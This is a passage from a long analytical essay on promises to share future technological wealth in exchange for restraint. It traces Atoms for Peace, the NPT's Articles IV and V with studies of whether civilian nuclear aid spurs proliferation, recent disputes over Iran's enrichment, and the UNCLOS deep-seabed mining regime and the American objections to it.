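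The electricity took much longer. At the end of 1970, seventeen years after the speech, the developing world had one working nuclear power station, at Tarapur, north of Bombay, where two American-built reactors had entered service the year before. Pakistan's first was still under construction. Most of the "power-starved areas" of Eisenhower's speech still had no nuclear electricity, and T in the acceptance condition had turned out to be decades.

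Smaller benefits came sooner, and they were useful but far short of the abundant power that had been promised. In 1958 thirteen member states offered 140 fellowships through the IAEA, and the agency was soon sending experts and equipment to help hospitals and farms use isotopes. By the mid-1990s its technical assistance was worth some $60 million a year.

### Too cheap to meter

Eisenhower had told the General Assembly that atomic power was "no dream of the future" and that the capability was "here today". He was almost right about the ability to generate electricity, as the small Soviet power station of 1954 soon showed, but this did not mean that reactors could generate it more cheaply than coal.

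The best-known forecast of the period came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who told a dinner of science writers in September 1954 that "our children will enjoy electrical energy too cheap to meter". Strauss's son and some historians have said that he was thinking of fusion, which his commission was researching in secret. Others think he meant atomic power in general, and the sentence does not settle the question. Either way, he was describing a future generation's electricity, not promising a price to the countries that signed agreements in 1955.

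Others shared Strauss's optimism. Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided at Geneva in 1955, predicted that scientists would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In 1957 a group of experts recommended that the six Euratom countries have 15,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1967, but the countries reached less than a quarter of that.

Some forecasts at the time were more sober. The IAEA's first programme, drawn up in 1957, assumed that its main technical work would initially be in medicine and agriculture. By the second Geneva conference, in 1958, hopes of cheap power were already fading. Fischer identifies Oyster Creek, an American plant of the 1960s, as the first truly competitive station. Orders then came from the United States, western Europe and Japan well before they came from poorer countries, so the wealth that nuclear power did produce arrived late and went first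 to countries that were already rich.

### Did it slow the arms race?

Between 1952 and 1960 the American arsenal grew almost sixteenfold and the Soviet arsenal thirty-four-fold. The United States was adding about 2,200 warheads a year, and all the fuel it pledged to the store was equivalent to about a month of that growth. The American arsenal peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, while the Soviet arsenal kept growing into the 1980s.

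Rising totals do not prove that the offer had no effect, since the arsenals might have grown even faster without it. But the store could slow the race only by taking material away from bomb factories, and it took almost none. Fischer calls the store a "technical fix" for a political problem. He argues that no arrangement for storing uranium could make the two governments shrink their arsenals before they had decided to. The Soviet Union had no reason to give up much of a material that was still scarce and valuable. Within a decade, highly enriched uranium was so plentiful that the store would have done little even if both sides had filled it.

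### A bargain or a campaign?

Some evidence suggests that Eisenhower meant what he said. He told reporters that the United States would donate "a decent proportion" of its material alongside the Soviet Union, according to a transcript kept by the American Presidency Project. American negotiators largely dropped the idea of a common store while the Soviet Union stayed out of the talks, but they returned to it after Moscow joined. The American pledge was a hundred times the size of the Soviet one.

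There is at least as much evidence of a contest for public opinion. The speech grew out of Operation Candor, a plan to talk frankly to the public about nuclear danger. Sokolski notes that Eisenhower's psychological warfare adviser, C. D. Jackson, led the operation. American information officials later drew up a calendar of weapons events and peaceful ones to help time their announcements. When Congress was debating the 1954 act, Senator John Pastore said that if the Soviet Union was first to bring atomic energy to the power-starved nations of Asia, "we shall have lost the battle".

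By 1956 American officials had begun to admit to themselves that promoting nuclear energy conflicted with controlling it, and they doubted that effective safeguards were technically possible. One task force thought that a single medium-sized chemical plant would need forty full-time inspectors. John Hall, who ran international affairs at the Atomic Energy Commission, considered whether the United States should withdraw its offer. He concluded that it should not, because Eisenhower would lose face and less careful suppliers would take over the market.

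Hall's second serious reason also concerned the spread of weapons. Hall argued that other countries would learn the technology whatever Washington did, and a supplier could at least attach conditions. The British writer Leonard Beaton was not convinced, and thought in 1966 that only a social psychologist could explain why the nuclear powers had expected to make the world safer by spreading the industry that produces bombs.

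Eisenhower could well have been sincere about arms control and still have wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. His diary shows that he expected a successful fuel store to widen the American lead. For Moscow, that was the problem with the offer, whatever Washington's motives. The United States did deliver reactors, training and information to other countries, but it decided who received them.

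### What lasted

The IAEA took years to begin inspections. Its board held 25 meetings on whether to hire the first safeguards staff. In 1959 it agreed to apply safeguards to three tons of natural uranium that Canada had sold to Japan, and in 1962 the agency carried out its first inspection, at a research reactor in Norway. The Soviet Union and India had resisted many of these steps.

Then the Soviet position changed. From about 1963, Moscow and Washington both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and safeguards served that purpose without limiting their own arsenals. The agency drew up two much fuller inspection systems between 1964 and 1971, the second for the NPT. By 1987 it had safeguards agreements with 96 states.

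Much of this rests on a short clause that Thailand, probably with American prompting, proposed at the 1956 conference. It allowed the IAEA to inspect any of a country's nuclear activities at that country's request. Some delegates thought the clause naive because they could not imagine a government asking to be inspected. The committee tidying up the statute, working late one night, did not bother to specify who would pay for such inspections.

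## Did access to civilian nuclear technology keep states from seeking weapons?

In his 1953 speech, Eisenhower left the terms of his nuclear bargain loose. Negotiators tightened them in the 1960s, after France and China had also tested bombs, and the NPT opened for signature in 1968. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Why the United States Should Remain Engaged on Nuclear Power* (2020) calls the treaty the "legal embodiment" of Eisenhower's bargain.

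In Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that had not exploded a nuclear device by the start of 1967 promise never to acquire one. In Article III they accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, whoever supplied it, which is a much larger concession than Atoms for Peace required. The five countries that had already tested (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to help others get weapons. They also promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the article sets no deadline.

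Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets out the civilian benefits offered in exchange for forgoing weapons. It recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. It does not oblige any particular country to sell anything, and it gives no amounts, prices or dates, so the share (s) and the delay (T) in the acceptance condition are both unspecified.

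### Article V and the explosions that nobody delivered

Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a clearer example of a promise to share future wealth. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours and to free natural gas from rock. Because the same devices could be used as weapons, Article II barred states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them for any purpose. India, Brazil and Argentina objected to giving up a technology that might prove valuable. Under Article V, the nuclear powers would share the benefits of peaceful explosions without discrimination, charging as little as possible and excluding research costs. Talks on creating an international body to arrange this were to begin soon after the treaty took effect.

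No country ever received a peaceful nuclear explosion under Article V, mainly because the technology disappointed its promoters. The American programme, Project Plowshare, carried out 27 tests and ended in the 1970s without finding a commercial use. The natural gas released by its explosions was slightly radioactive, and utilities did not want it. In 1970 an official American commission on a new Central American canal advised against counting on nuclear excavation. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred peaceful explosions, some to put out gas-well fires, but did not turn them into a service for other countries.

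Peaceful nuclear explosions also faced legal and political obstacles. A 1963 treaty already banned any nuclear explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, which would have ruled out using them to dig many canals. No one could devise a peaceful explosion from which its makers would learn nothing about weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force, but the NPT's members agreed in 2000 to interpret Article V in light of it.

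Article V could fail without anyone breaking a promise, because peaceful nuclear explosions turned out to produce almost no wealth to share. Its generous terms therefore made no difference. The countries that had given up such explosions lost little, but they could not have known that in 1968.

### India's test and the suppliers' response

India never signed the NPT. On 18 May 1974 it exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. The United States had provided heavy water for it. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, and it maintained that it had done so. Few governments believed this, but the claim was awkward to refute while both superpowers were still running peaceful nuclear explosion programmes.

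Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear policy for the funding adviser Longview Philanthropy, describes the reaction in the magazine Asterisk. The CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to build a bomb. Exporters agreed on a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and some of them began meeting as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary rules for nuclear trade.

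The rules became stricter over time. From 1978 the United States required its customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including any it had not supplied, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992. The United States also tried to stop sales of enrichment technology, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing technology, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. Both have civilian uses but can also produce material for bombs. In the 1970s, US efforts to block such exports or attach stricter safeguards to them wholly or partly succeeded in Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan.

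To many recipients this looked like a narrower promise than the one they had signed. After a country outside the treaty misused foreign help, countries inside it found some of the most valuable technology harder to buy. *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age* (Nephew and Bowen, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) describes a "resonant, arguably justified" feeling among these countries that a cartel controls their access. When President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 to end sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it, the suppliers did not adopt the plan. Some governments refused to accept any new limits until Israel joined the NPT. The grievance grew in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main condition, opening nuclear trade to a country that had never given up weapons.

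The suppliers could justify refusing to sell equipment that would bring a buyer close to a bomb, because Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes the right to nuclear energy subject to the ban on weapons. Stricter export controls also gave recipients some benefit, since a country that cannot buy a reprocessing plant may be glad that its neighbour cannot either. But the suppliers decided which equipment to withhold, and they did so after the recipients had already promised not to seek weapons.

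### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

Offering civilian nuclear help in exchange for restraint could backfire if the help makes bombs easier to build. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this with more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they also faced a military threat. The pattern held even for help that suppliers considered harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann also used short histories of the Indian and Pakistani programmes to show how the help mattered.

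Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's own aid projects for its members since 1972. They found that countries were significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they had received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel. This is uncomfortable for defenders of the treaty, since the agency's help is the part of Article IV that most members see. The result does not extend to the agency's many projects in hospitals and on farms.

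The political scientist Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He counted only power reactors, leaving out research reactors and agreements on paper. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, his main data set records whether the country began to pursue weapons the following year. The table gives his annual rates and the number of cases they imply.

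| How Miller defines an energy programme | Countries without one | Countries with one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.25% a year (14 starts in 5,606 country-years) | 0.17% a year (1 start in 592) |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.20% a year (11 starts in 5,418) | 0.51% a year (4 starts in 780) |

On the broader definition, countries with energy programmes were two and a half times as likely to start seeking weapons as countries without them. That difference depends on four cases, and Iran is doubtful because work on its power reactor had stopped when the weapons programme began. Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. Once Miller accounted for these differences, an energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by 40 per cent, which he could not distinguish from chance, while industrial capacity multiplied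 them by more than seven. In seven of his nine versions of the analysis, energy programmes appeared to reduce the odds, but their effect was not statistically significant in any of the nine.

Among countries that did seek weapons after 1954, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, compared with three of the eight without. North Korea is hard to classify, and counting it among the countries with energy programmes changes the success rates to 50 per cent with a programme and about 29 per cent without. Miller acknowledges that weapons programmes are too rare for the statistics to be very powerful. His figures make a large effect unlikely, but a modest one could easily go undetected.

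Miller argues that an energy programme makes it technically easier but politically harder to build a bomb. Reactors attract scrutiny from inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies. They also need fuel, and when Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country that imports fuel could lose its supply, and part of its electricity, if it were caught seeking a bomb. Several governments avoided these risks by keeping their weapons work separate from any power programme. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq, partly because it expected Iraq to start with a large reactor. Iraq went on to pursue enrichment in secret.

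Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power station. They could have gained training and contacts without becoming dependent on foreign fuel. A supplier cannot take back a scientist's training, but a power station needs new fuel every year or two. Fuel supply therefore resembles the instalments that a restraint bargain needs, except that here they protect the supplier, which can stop deliveries if the recipient cheats.

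### Yugoslavia's scientists

Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, disputes an assumption behind much of this argument, that a recipient gains whatever a supplier gives. Building a bomb takes years of secret work by people with hands-on skill, and equipment supplies neither the skill nor the commitment.

Hymans concludes that foreign contacts hastened the collapse of Yugoslavia's nuclear programme by giving its scientists other options. They could take jobs abroad, or stay and argue with their superiors, and they became less willing to serve President Tito's plans out of loyalty. Hymans chose Yugoslavia as a hard test because the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries gave its programme generous help at a time when controls were minimal. If aid builds weapons capacity, it should have done so there.

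Yugoslavia is only one case, and Miller lists it among the countries that considered weapons without ever taking major steps towards them. If Tito was not very determined, the collapse is weaker evidence about foreign aid. Hymans also accepts that aid increased the weapons capacity of some other states, and India is an obvious candidate. However, he cites statistical work by Philipp Bleek that did not support Fuhrmann's finding. Some of Bleek's models linked civilian help to a lower chance of acquiring weapons, though Bleek distrusted that link and suspected that an unmeasured factor was producing it.

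### Would they have held back anyway?

Bleek's suspicion applies to the whole field, because countries do not receive nuclear help or join treaties at random. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek training and reactors, which would make help look more dangerous than it is. Suppliers may also prefer customers they trust, which would have the opposite effect.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the same problem for treaty membership. One government signs because it never wanted weapons and can gain access to civilian technology. Another wants weapons but signs under pressure from its allies, and inspectors then get in its way. A third inherits its membership from earlier leaders and regrets it, but cannot leave without revealing its intentions. The treaty restrains only the last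 two, but all three look the same in the data and have reason to say that they never wanted a bomb.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce this problem in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year, then compared members with similar non-members. According to CSIS, they estimated the annual probability of pursuing weapons at 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. Of 13 earlier quantitative studies, six had linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship.

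The sixfold ratio is more informative than the two percentages. In Miller's data, countries began to pursue weapons in only about 0.24 per cent of country-years, far below even the members' rate in the 2016 study, so the two studies must differ in what they count or in their samples. The matching can also account only for factors that researchers can observe, and governments hide their interest in weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers theirs the most credible estimate so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle the matter.

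Even a perfect estimate of the NPT's effect would not show that access to technology caused it, because joining the treaty also brings inspections and exposes a country to sanctions if it cheats.

### The case that the bargain worked

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had just given him a list of eight that might get the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. More than sixty years later, nine countries have nuclear weapons. Since India's test, only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built them, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads. Robichaud points out in Asterisk that most other inventions of the 1940s, such as the jet engine and the computer, spread around the world.

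The NPT now has 191 parties. Nephew and Bowen take this as a sign that countries without nuclear weapons judged the terms favourable overall, and add that no country has developed such weapons while a member. That last claim is true only in a narrow sense. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006, but by 1992, while it was still a member, IAEA analysis suggested that it had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Still, one such case in more than half a century is a strong record for a treaty that asks almost every government to forgo nuclear weapons.

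It is harder to give Article IV the credit. If 31 countries had nuclear power programmes in 2017 and seven of those had nuclear weapons, only about two dozen of the more than 180 treaty members without weapons used nuclear power. The rest had received fellowships, medical isotopes and advice, or very little. Most were probably never going to build a bomb, so a small benefit was enough, as it had been under Atoms for Peace.

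### Alliances, sanctions and inspections

The countries that could have built bombs are the more revealing cases. Of the eight on McNamara's list, China, India, South Africa and Israel eventually built them, all while outside the NPT. Australia, Japan, West Germany and Sweden did not. Australia, Japan and West Germany were under American military protection, which Robichaud describes as transactional because allies had to forgo nuclear weapons to keep it. The Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. Many states want a bomb for security, which an alliance can provide and a power station cannot. In the acceptance condition, alliances raise R, the safety that comes with restraint, and lower C, the value of competing. Alliances do not explain every case of restraint, since Sweden had no formal guarantee.

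States that sought nuclear weapons risked sanctions and military attack. The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud thinks sanctions have had mixed results against determined governments but have deterred others from starting weapons programmes. Inspections helped less at first, because inspectors mostly checked sites that governments had declared. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, though accepting it is voluntary. By March 2023 it was in force in 141 countries.

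Civilian supply often worked together with other forms of pressure. *Nonproliferation, nuclear security, and the U.S. role in nuclear energy markets* (Bunn, 2017), a briefing by a Harvard specialist, credits American dominance of the reactor market with helping to persuade states to join the NPT and accept full safeguards. But it describes this as one element of a broader use of American power, "often not the most important", alongside sanctions, threats of force and threats to abandon allies. Access to technology seems to have mattered most where a country had come to depend on it and a supplier was willing to cut it off. This kind of influence relies on the threat of losing supply rather than on gratitude for a share of future wealth, and it works only as long as the suppliers act together.

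Robichaud gives even more weight to a general norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, which the NPT helped to spread. The norm has been much less effective at restraining the countries that already had them. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them.

### Iran and the right to enrich

Article IV does not mention enrichment, and the omission has become a dangerous ambiguity. Miller reads the article as covering peaceful technology that can include enrichment plants. In *Actually, the NPT doesn’t guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, Henry Sokolski's Nonproliferation Policy Education Center disagrees, citing the 1960s negotiations, in which diplomats from Britain, Sweden and a few developing countries argued against letting members make fuel. Their objections show that there was no agreement on a right to enrich, but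 the treaty did not ban it either. Several members without nuclear weapons, including Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, have enriched uranium for decades.

In a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for fifteen years in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to it, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent. The episode lowers q, the chance that the other side will keep its promise, for any country weighing a similar offer.

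The United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and went to war with it again on 28 February 2026. In *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime*, von Hippel and Mousavian (2026) argue that any country facing the threats Trump made in April 2026 would want a nuclear deterrent. Mousavian is a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, but their argument does not depend on sympathy for Iran. Iranian hardliners can now argue that restraint failed to make Iran safer. American officials reply that Iran had long denied inspectors access and had enriched uranium far beyond any civilian need.

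The quarrel dominated the NPT Review Conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on wording that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that wording and objected to the removal of a passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded sites. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on procedure.

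This was the third review conference in a row to fail. The first broke down over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the second over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. None of the three collapsed because rich countries had shared too little civilian technology. Many members without nuclear weapons were angrier about disarmament than about access to technology. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the commitments dropped from the draft, including a statement that the treaty's indefinite extension did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

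The argument over enrichment continued into December. The Dominican Republic Post's *Iran refutes UN chief’s claim that NPT caps enrichment* (2026) reported remarks by UN secretary-general António Guterres at a forum in Doha. Iran's mission in Vienna replied that neither the NPT nor any other binding agreement sets a 3 per cent ceiling, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Iran is right that the NPT contains no percentage limit. Its position is much weaker on the separate question of whether a country can rely on Article IV while failing to satisfy inspectors under Article III.

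Iran remains in the nuclear treaty. In November it said it had not suspended its commitments (*Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026). But later that month the lawmaker Ebrahim Azizi said that bills to leave the treaty were already registered in parliament and that members had the will to pass them (Dmitry Tserkovny in the Russian magazine *Profil*, 2026).

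### Paying more for a clearer promise

Nephew and Bowen want the United States to offer better terms to countries that have not yet built enrichment or reprocessing plants. American law requires a formal "123 agreement" before major nuclear exports. Since 2009 every new agreement has made the Additional Protocol a condition of supply, but only the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan have also given up enrichment and reprocessing. The Emirates wanted to show that a large power programme could do without either technology. Taiwan probably cared at least as much about American support against China.

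The paper criticizes Washington for asking countries to surrender a capability before they really understand what they will get for it. It proposes writing specific benefits into the agreement itself. The United States might finance up to 85 per cent of the cost of new reactors, for perhaps 2,000 to 5,000 megawatts, if the buyer agreed not to host enrichment or reprocessing plants. It could approve fuel exports for decades at a time instead of licensing each refuelling. With Britain and France, it could also guarantee enrichment and reprocessing services at market rates to any country that made a binding promise to do without its own plants.

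These terms would improve several parts of the acceptance condition at once. The loan would arrive when construction began, so T would be short, and three suppliers would be less likely to let a customer down than one. The offer would still have to compete with those from Russia and China, which provide easier finance with fewer conditions. The last two reactors completed in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, also cost more than twice the original estimate. Nephew and Bowen warn that buying out a country's ambitions may work only before it has built something expensive to give up, which would exclude Iran.

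Each concession to one country also affects what the next will demand. The Emirates gave up enrichment on the understanding that their neighbours would not be allowed to keep it, and the nuclear agreements with Iran in 2013 and 2015 tested that understanding. Saudi Arabia has insisted on being allowed to enrich uranium itself. Trump has approved a nuclear agreement with the Saudis that appears to leave that possibility open, according to the MIT Center for International Studies' *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*.

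## How was deep-seabed wealth to be shared, and why did industrial states refuse?

While diplomats were finishing the NPT, Malta asked the United Nations to share out a resource that nobody had begun to use. On 1 November 1967 its ambassador, Arvid Pardo, gave a speech about the ocean floor that took up two meetings of a General Assembly committee. The first half, printed in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), covered offshore oil and gas, undersea weapons, the law of the seabed, radioactive waste and manganese nodules. The nodules are lumps of metal, often the size and shape of a potato, that lie on the seabed at depths of up to 6,000 metres. They later became the main subject of the negotiations over seabed mining.

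Pardo took his figures for the nodules from a 1965 book by John Mero, an American mining specialist. By those figures, the nodules of the Pacific alone held enough nickel to last 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, and enough copper to last 6,000. Known reserves on land would last 100 years for nickel and 40 for copper. Mero thought a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for $28.50 and recover metals worth between $40 and $100.

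Pardo feared a scramble for the seabed. A 1958 convention let coastal states claim it to whatever depth they could exploit, so a country's rights would grow with its technology. He expected the leading powers to take the best areas, put weapons on some of them and keep everyone else away. Unrestricted mining would also hold down the price of metals that poorer countries exported.

Pardo's remedy was an international agency that would control the seabed as a trustee for all countries. Malta's memorandum to the United Nations that August had proposed using the net proceeds mainly to develop poor countries. According to Odunton (2012), in *The United Nations Law of the Sea Convention at Thirty*, Pardo repeated in his speech that those countries should have preference in any financial benefits.

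Pardo called the seabed a "common heritage of mankind". *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) traces the idea to nineteenth-century jurists and the wording to Prince Wan Waithayakon of Thailand, who applied it to the sea at a UN conference in 1958. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson said that the ocean floor must remain "the legacy of all human beings". Pardo attached the phrase to a particular source of wealth and to a body that would manage it.

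He also told the committee that commercial exploitation was "imminent". But in February 1968 the UN secretary-general, U Thant, reported that most people in the business thought the nodules' prospects were highly uncertain and likely to remain so for years, perhaps even a decade or two. In 1970 Mero still predicted that five mining operations would be running by 1975 and perhaps fifty by 2000. Glassner (1976), in *The Illusory Treasure of Davy Jones' Locker*, checked the forecast and found no mining operations running.

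### Who had to hold back

In December 1969 the General Assembly declared that until an international system existed, states and companies must not exploit the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and that nobody would recognise claims to it. In her introduction to *The Common Heritage* (Pardo, 1975), a collection of Pardo's speeches, Elisabeth Mann Borgese credits him with first proposing such a moratorium in 1967. The declaration passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. Most industrial countries opposed it, and the American delegate pointed out that it had no binding legal force.

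A year later the Assembly adopted a declaration of principles by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. It said that the deep seabed and its resources were the common heritage of mankind, that no state could own any part of them, and that a future treaty would govern all mining and share the benefits fairly, with particular regard to developing countries. Developing countries took this to mean that nobody could mine before there was a treaty, but the United States, which had voted for the declaration, maintained that mining was still one of the freedoms of the high seas.

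The restraint therefore applied to the few countries whose companies might soon be able to mine, while most of the benefits would go to countries that could not. In 1946 the technological leader had offered a rival a share of future wealth if the rival held back. In the seabed negotiations, the developing countries, which were the majority and had no mining programmes to give up in return, asked the technological leaders to hold back, and then to pay once they started mining.

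A share of the proceeds was therefore no inducement to the United States, which could hope to keep all the proceeds of its own mines. The inducements were immediate benefits of restraint, which belong under R in the acceptance condition. One was secure title to mining areas. A White House conference had concluded in 1965 that miners would need exclusive rights to large areas, and rights recognised by only one government would be poor security for a bank loan. Another was the chance to negotiate other parts of the law of the sea. From 1973 the seabed talks were part of a much larger UN conference, at which the United States wanted guaranteed passage for its ships and aircraft through the world's straits.

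The United States at first supported sharing seabed wealth. In May 1970 President Nixon proposed that countries give up their claims to the seabed below a depth of 200 metres, and that mining there yield "substantial mineral royalties" for purposes such as aid to developing countries. The magazine Resources described the American draft treaty that followed as the first real attempt to give substance to the idea of a common heritage.

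Coastal states then took much of that heritage for themselves. By 1975 most governments at the conference supported national economic zones reaching 200 nautical miles from shore. Glassner calculated that these zones would enclose about 36 per cent of the sea, and that extending national rights to the edge of the continental margin would take another five million square nautical miles, mainly benefiting Canada, Australia, the Soviet Union, Norway and Argentina. Nearly all the oil and gas that companies could hope to reach in the near future lay inside these limits, which left mainly the nodules to share. Poor coastal countries led the campaign for wider zones, although rich countries gained more from them.

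### Kissinger's offer

The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, wanted an international company called the Enterprise to do all the mining, under a governing body in which every country had one vote. The industrial countries wanted an effective veto in an agency that would issue licences to their companies and set no limit on output. In 1967, Pardo had thought it "hardly likely" that countries able to mine would accept a body in which small states had as many votes as the superpowers.

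Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, tried to break the deadlock in 1976. In April he accepted that the Enterprise could mine alongside private companies, and proposed that every company identify two sites and let the new international body take one. He also accepted temporary limits on production. In September he offered to help finance the Enterprise so that it could start at about the same time as the companies, and to include technology-transfer provisions that would gradually neutralise the industrial countries' advantage. The idea of a later conference to review the whole system also dates from that September. In 1982 the United States rejected a treaty that contained a version of each of these proposals.

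### One application, step by step

The conference adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea on 30 April 1982. Part XI created the International Seabed Authority to license and regulate mining. The Authority had an Assembly of all member states, a Council of 36 members, and a mining company called the Enterprise. An example helps explain the rules. A hypothetical consortium applies to mine two million tonnes of dry nodules a year, which is at the lower end of what real consortia intended, according to Glassner.

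The consortium first needs a member state to sponsor it. It pays $500,000 and proposes an area large enough for two mines, divided into halves of equal estimated value, with its survey data for both. The International Seabed Authority then has 45 days to choose which half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Because the consortium does not know which half it will lose, it has a reason to divide the area fairly. The Authority also receives the reserved site before any mining begins, and the applicant has paid for the prospecting.

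Next the consortium needs permission to produce. To protect mines on land, Part XI used nickel demand to set a ceiling on seabed output for about 25 years. The ceiling equalled the growth in world nickel demand over the five years before the first commercial mining, plus 60 per cent of the growth after that. If demand starts at 700,000 tonnes and grows by 3 per cent a year, it rises by about 111,500 tonnes over five years. Adding 60 per cent of the sixth year's growth, or 14,600 tonnes, gives a ceiling of about 126,000 tonnes. The Enterprise has first claim to 38,000 tonnes of this, leaving about 88,000.

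The richest Pacific nodules are about 1.9 per cent nickel, so our consortium would produce up to 38,000 tonnes of nickel a year. The first year's ceiling would therefore leave room for two such mines besides the Enterprise. A third consortium would have to wait for demand to grow.

The consortium must also promise to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable commercial terms" if the Enterprise cannot buy something as good on the open market. A developing country working the reserved half of the area can ask for the same. If another firm owns some of the equipment, the consortium must get that firm's written agreement to sell it or not use it. These duties last until the Enterprise has been in commercial production for ten years.

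Member states lend half the money for the Enterprise's first mine interest-free, in proportion to their UN dues, and guarantee the Enterprise's borrowing for the other half. Under the UN scale of the time, the American share would have been about a quarter. A government that sponsored a mining company would thus be helping to set up that company's competitor.

Once its contract is signed, the consortium owes a fee of $1 million a year. When production begins, it can choose to pay either a royalty of 5 per cent of the value of its metals for ten years and 12 per cent after that, or a smaller royalty plus a share of its profits. If the metals sell for $400 million a year, the first option comes to $20 million a year, rising to $48 million after ten years.

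That money first covers the running costs of the International Seabed Authority. The rest can go to the Enterprise, to developing countries whose mines have suffered from the competition, and to states generally, with special regard to poor countries and to peoples not yet independent. Part XI contains no formula for dividing the money. The Council has to agree on one by consensus before the Assembly can approve it, so the share was still unknown when countries signed. It might have been small. Split evenly among 120 developing countries, the first $20 million would give each about $167,000 a year, before any deductions.

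### The objections

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, when the treaty was nearly finished, and ordered a review of it. A year later he said the United States needed a treaty that would not discourage seabed mining, as the production ceiling would. He also wanted it to assure qualified companies access to sites, without the risk that the Enterprise would monopolise them, and to make voting reflect each country's economic interests and financial contribution. The draft guaranteed the Soviet bloc three seats on the Council, but for most of the negotiations it did not guarantee the United States any.

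Reagan also objected to the review conference, at which members would reconsider the whole system fifteen years after commercial mining began. If they could not agree within another five years, three-quarters of them could change it for everyone, and the United States might be bound by terms the Senate had never approved. He also opposed compulsory transfer of private technology and funding for national liberation movements, which the treaty seemed to allow by referring to peoples not yet independent. He did not want the treaty to set bad precedents for other international organisations.

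The last point mattered because in 1974 the UN General Assembly had called for a "New International Economic Order", a programme to shift wealth and control of resources towards developing countries. Nandan and colleagues note that American negotiators worried about keeping their position on the seabed consistent with their position in those wider UN talks. A concession over nodules might have given away little by itself, but much more if it became a model for agreements on trade, patents or other raw materials.

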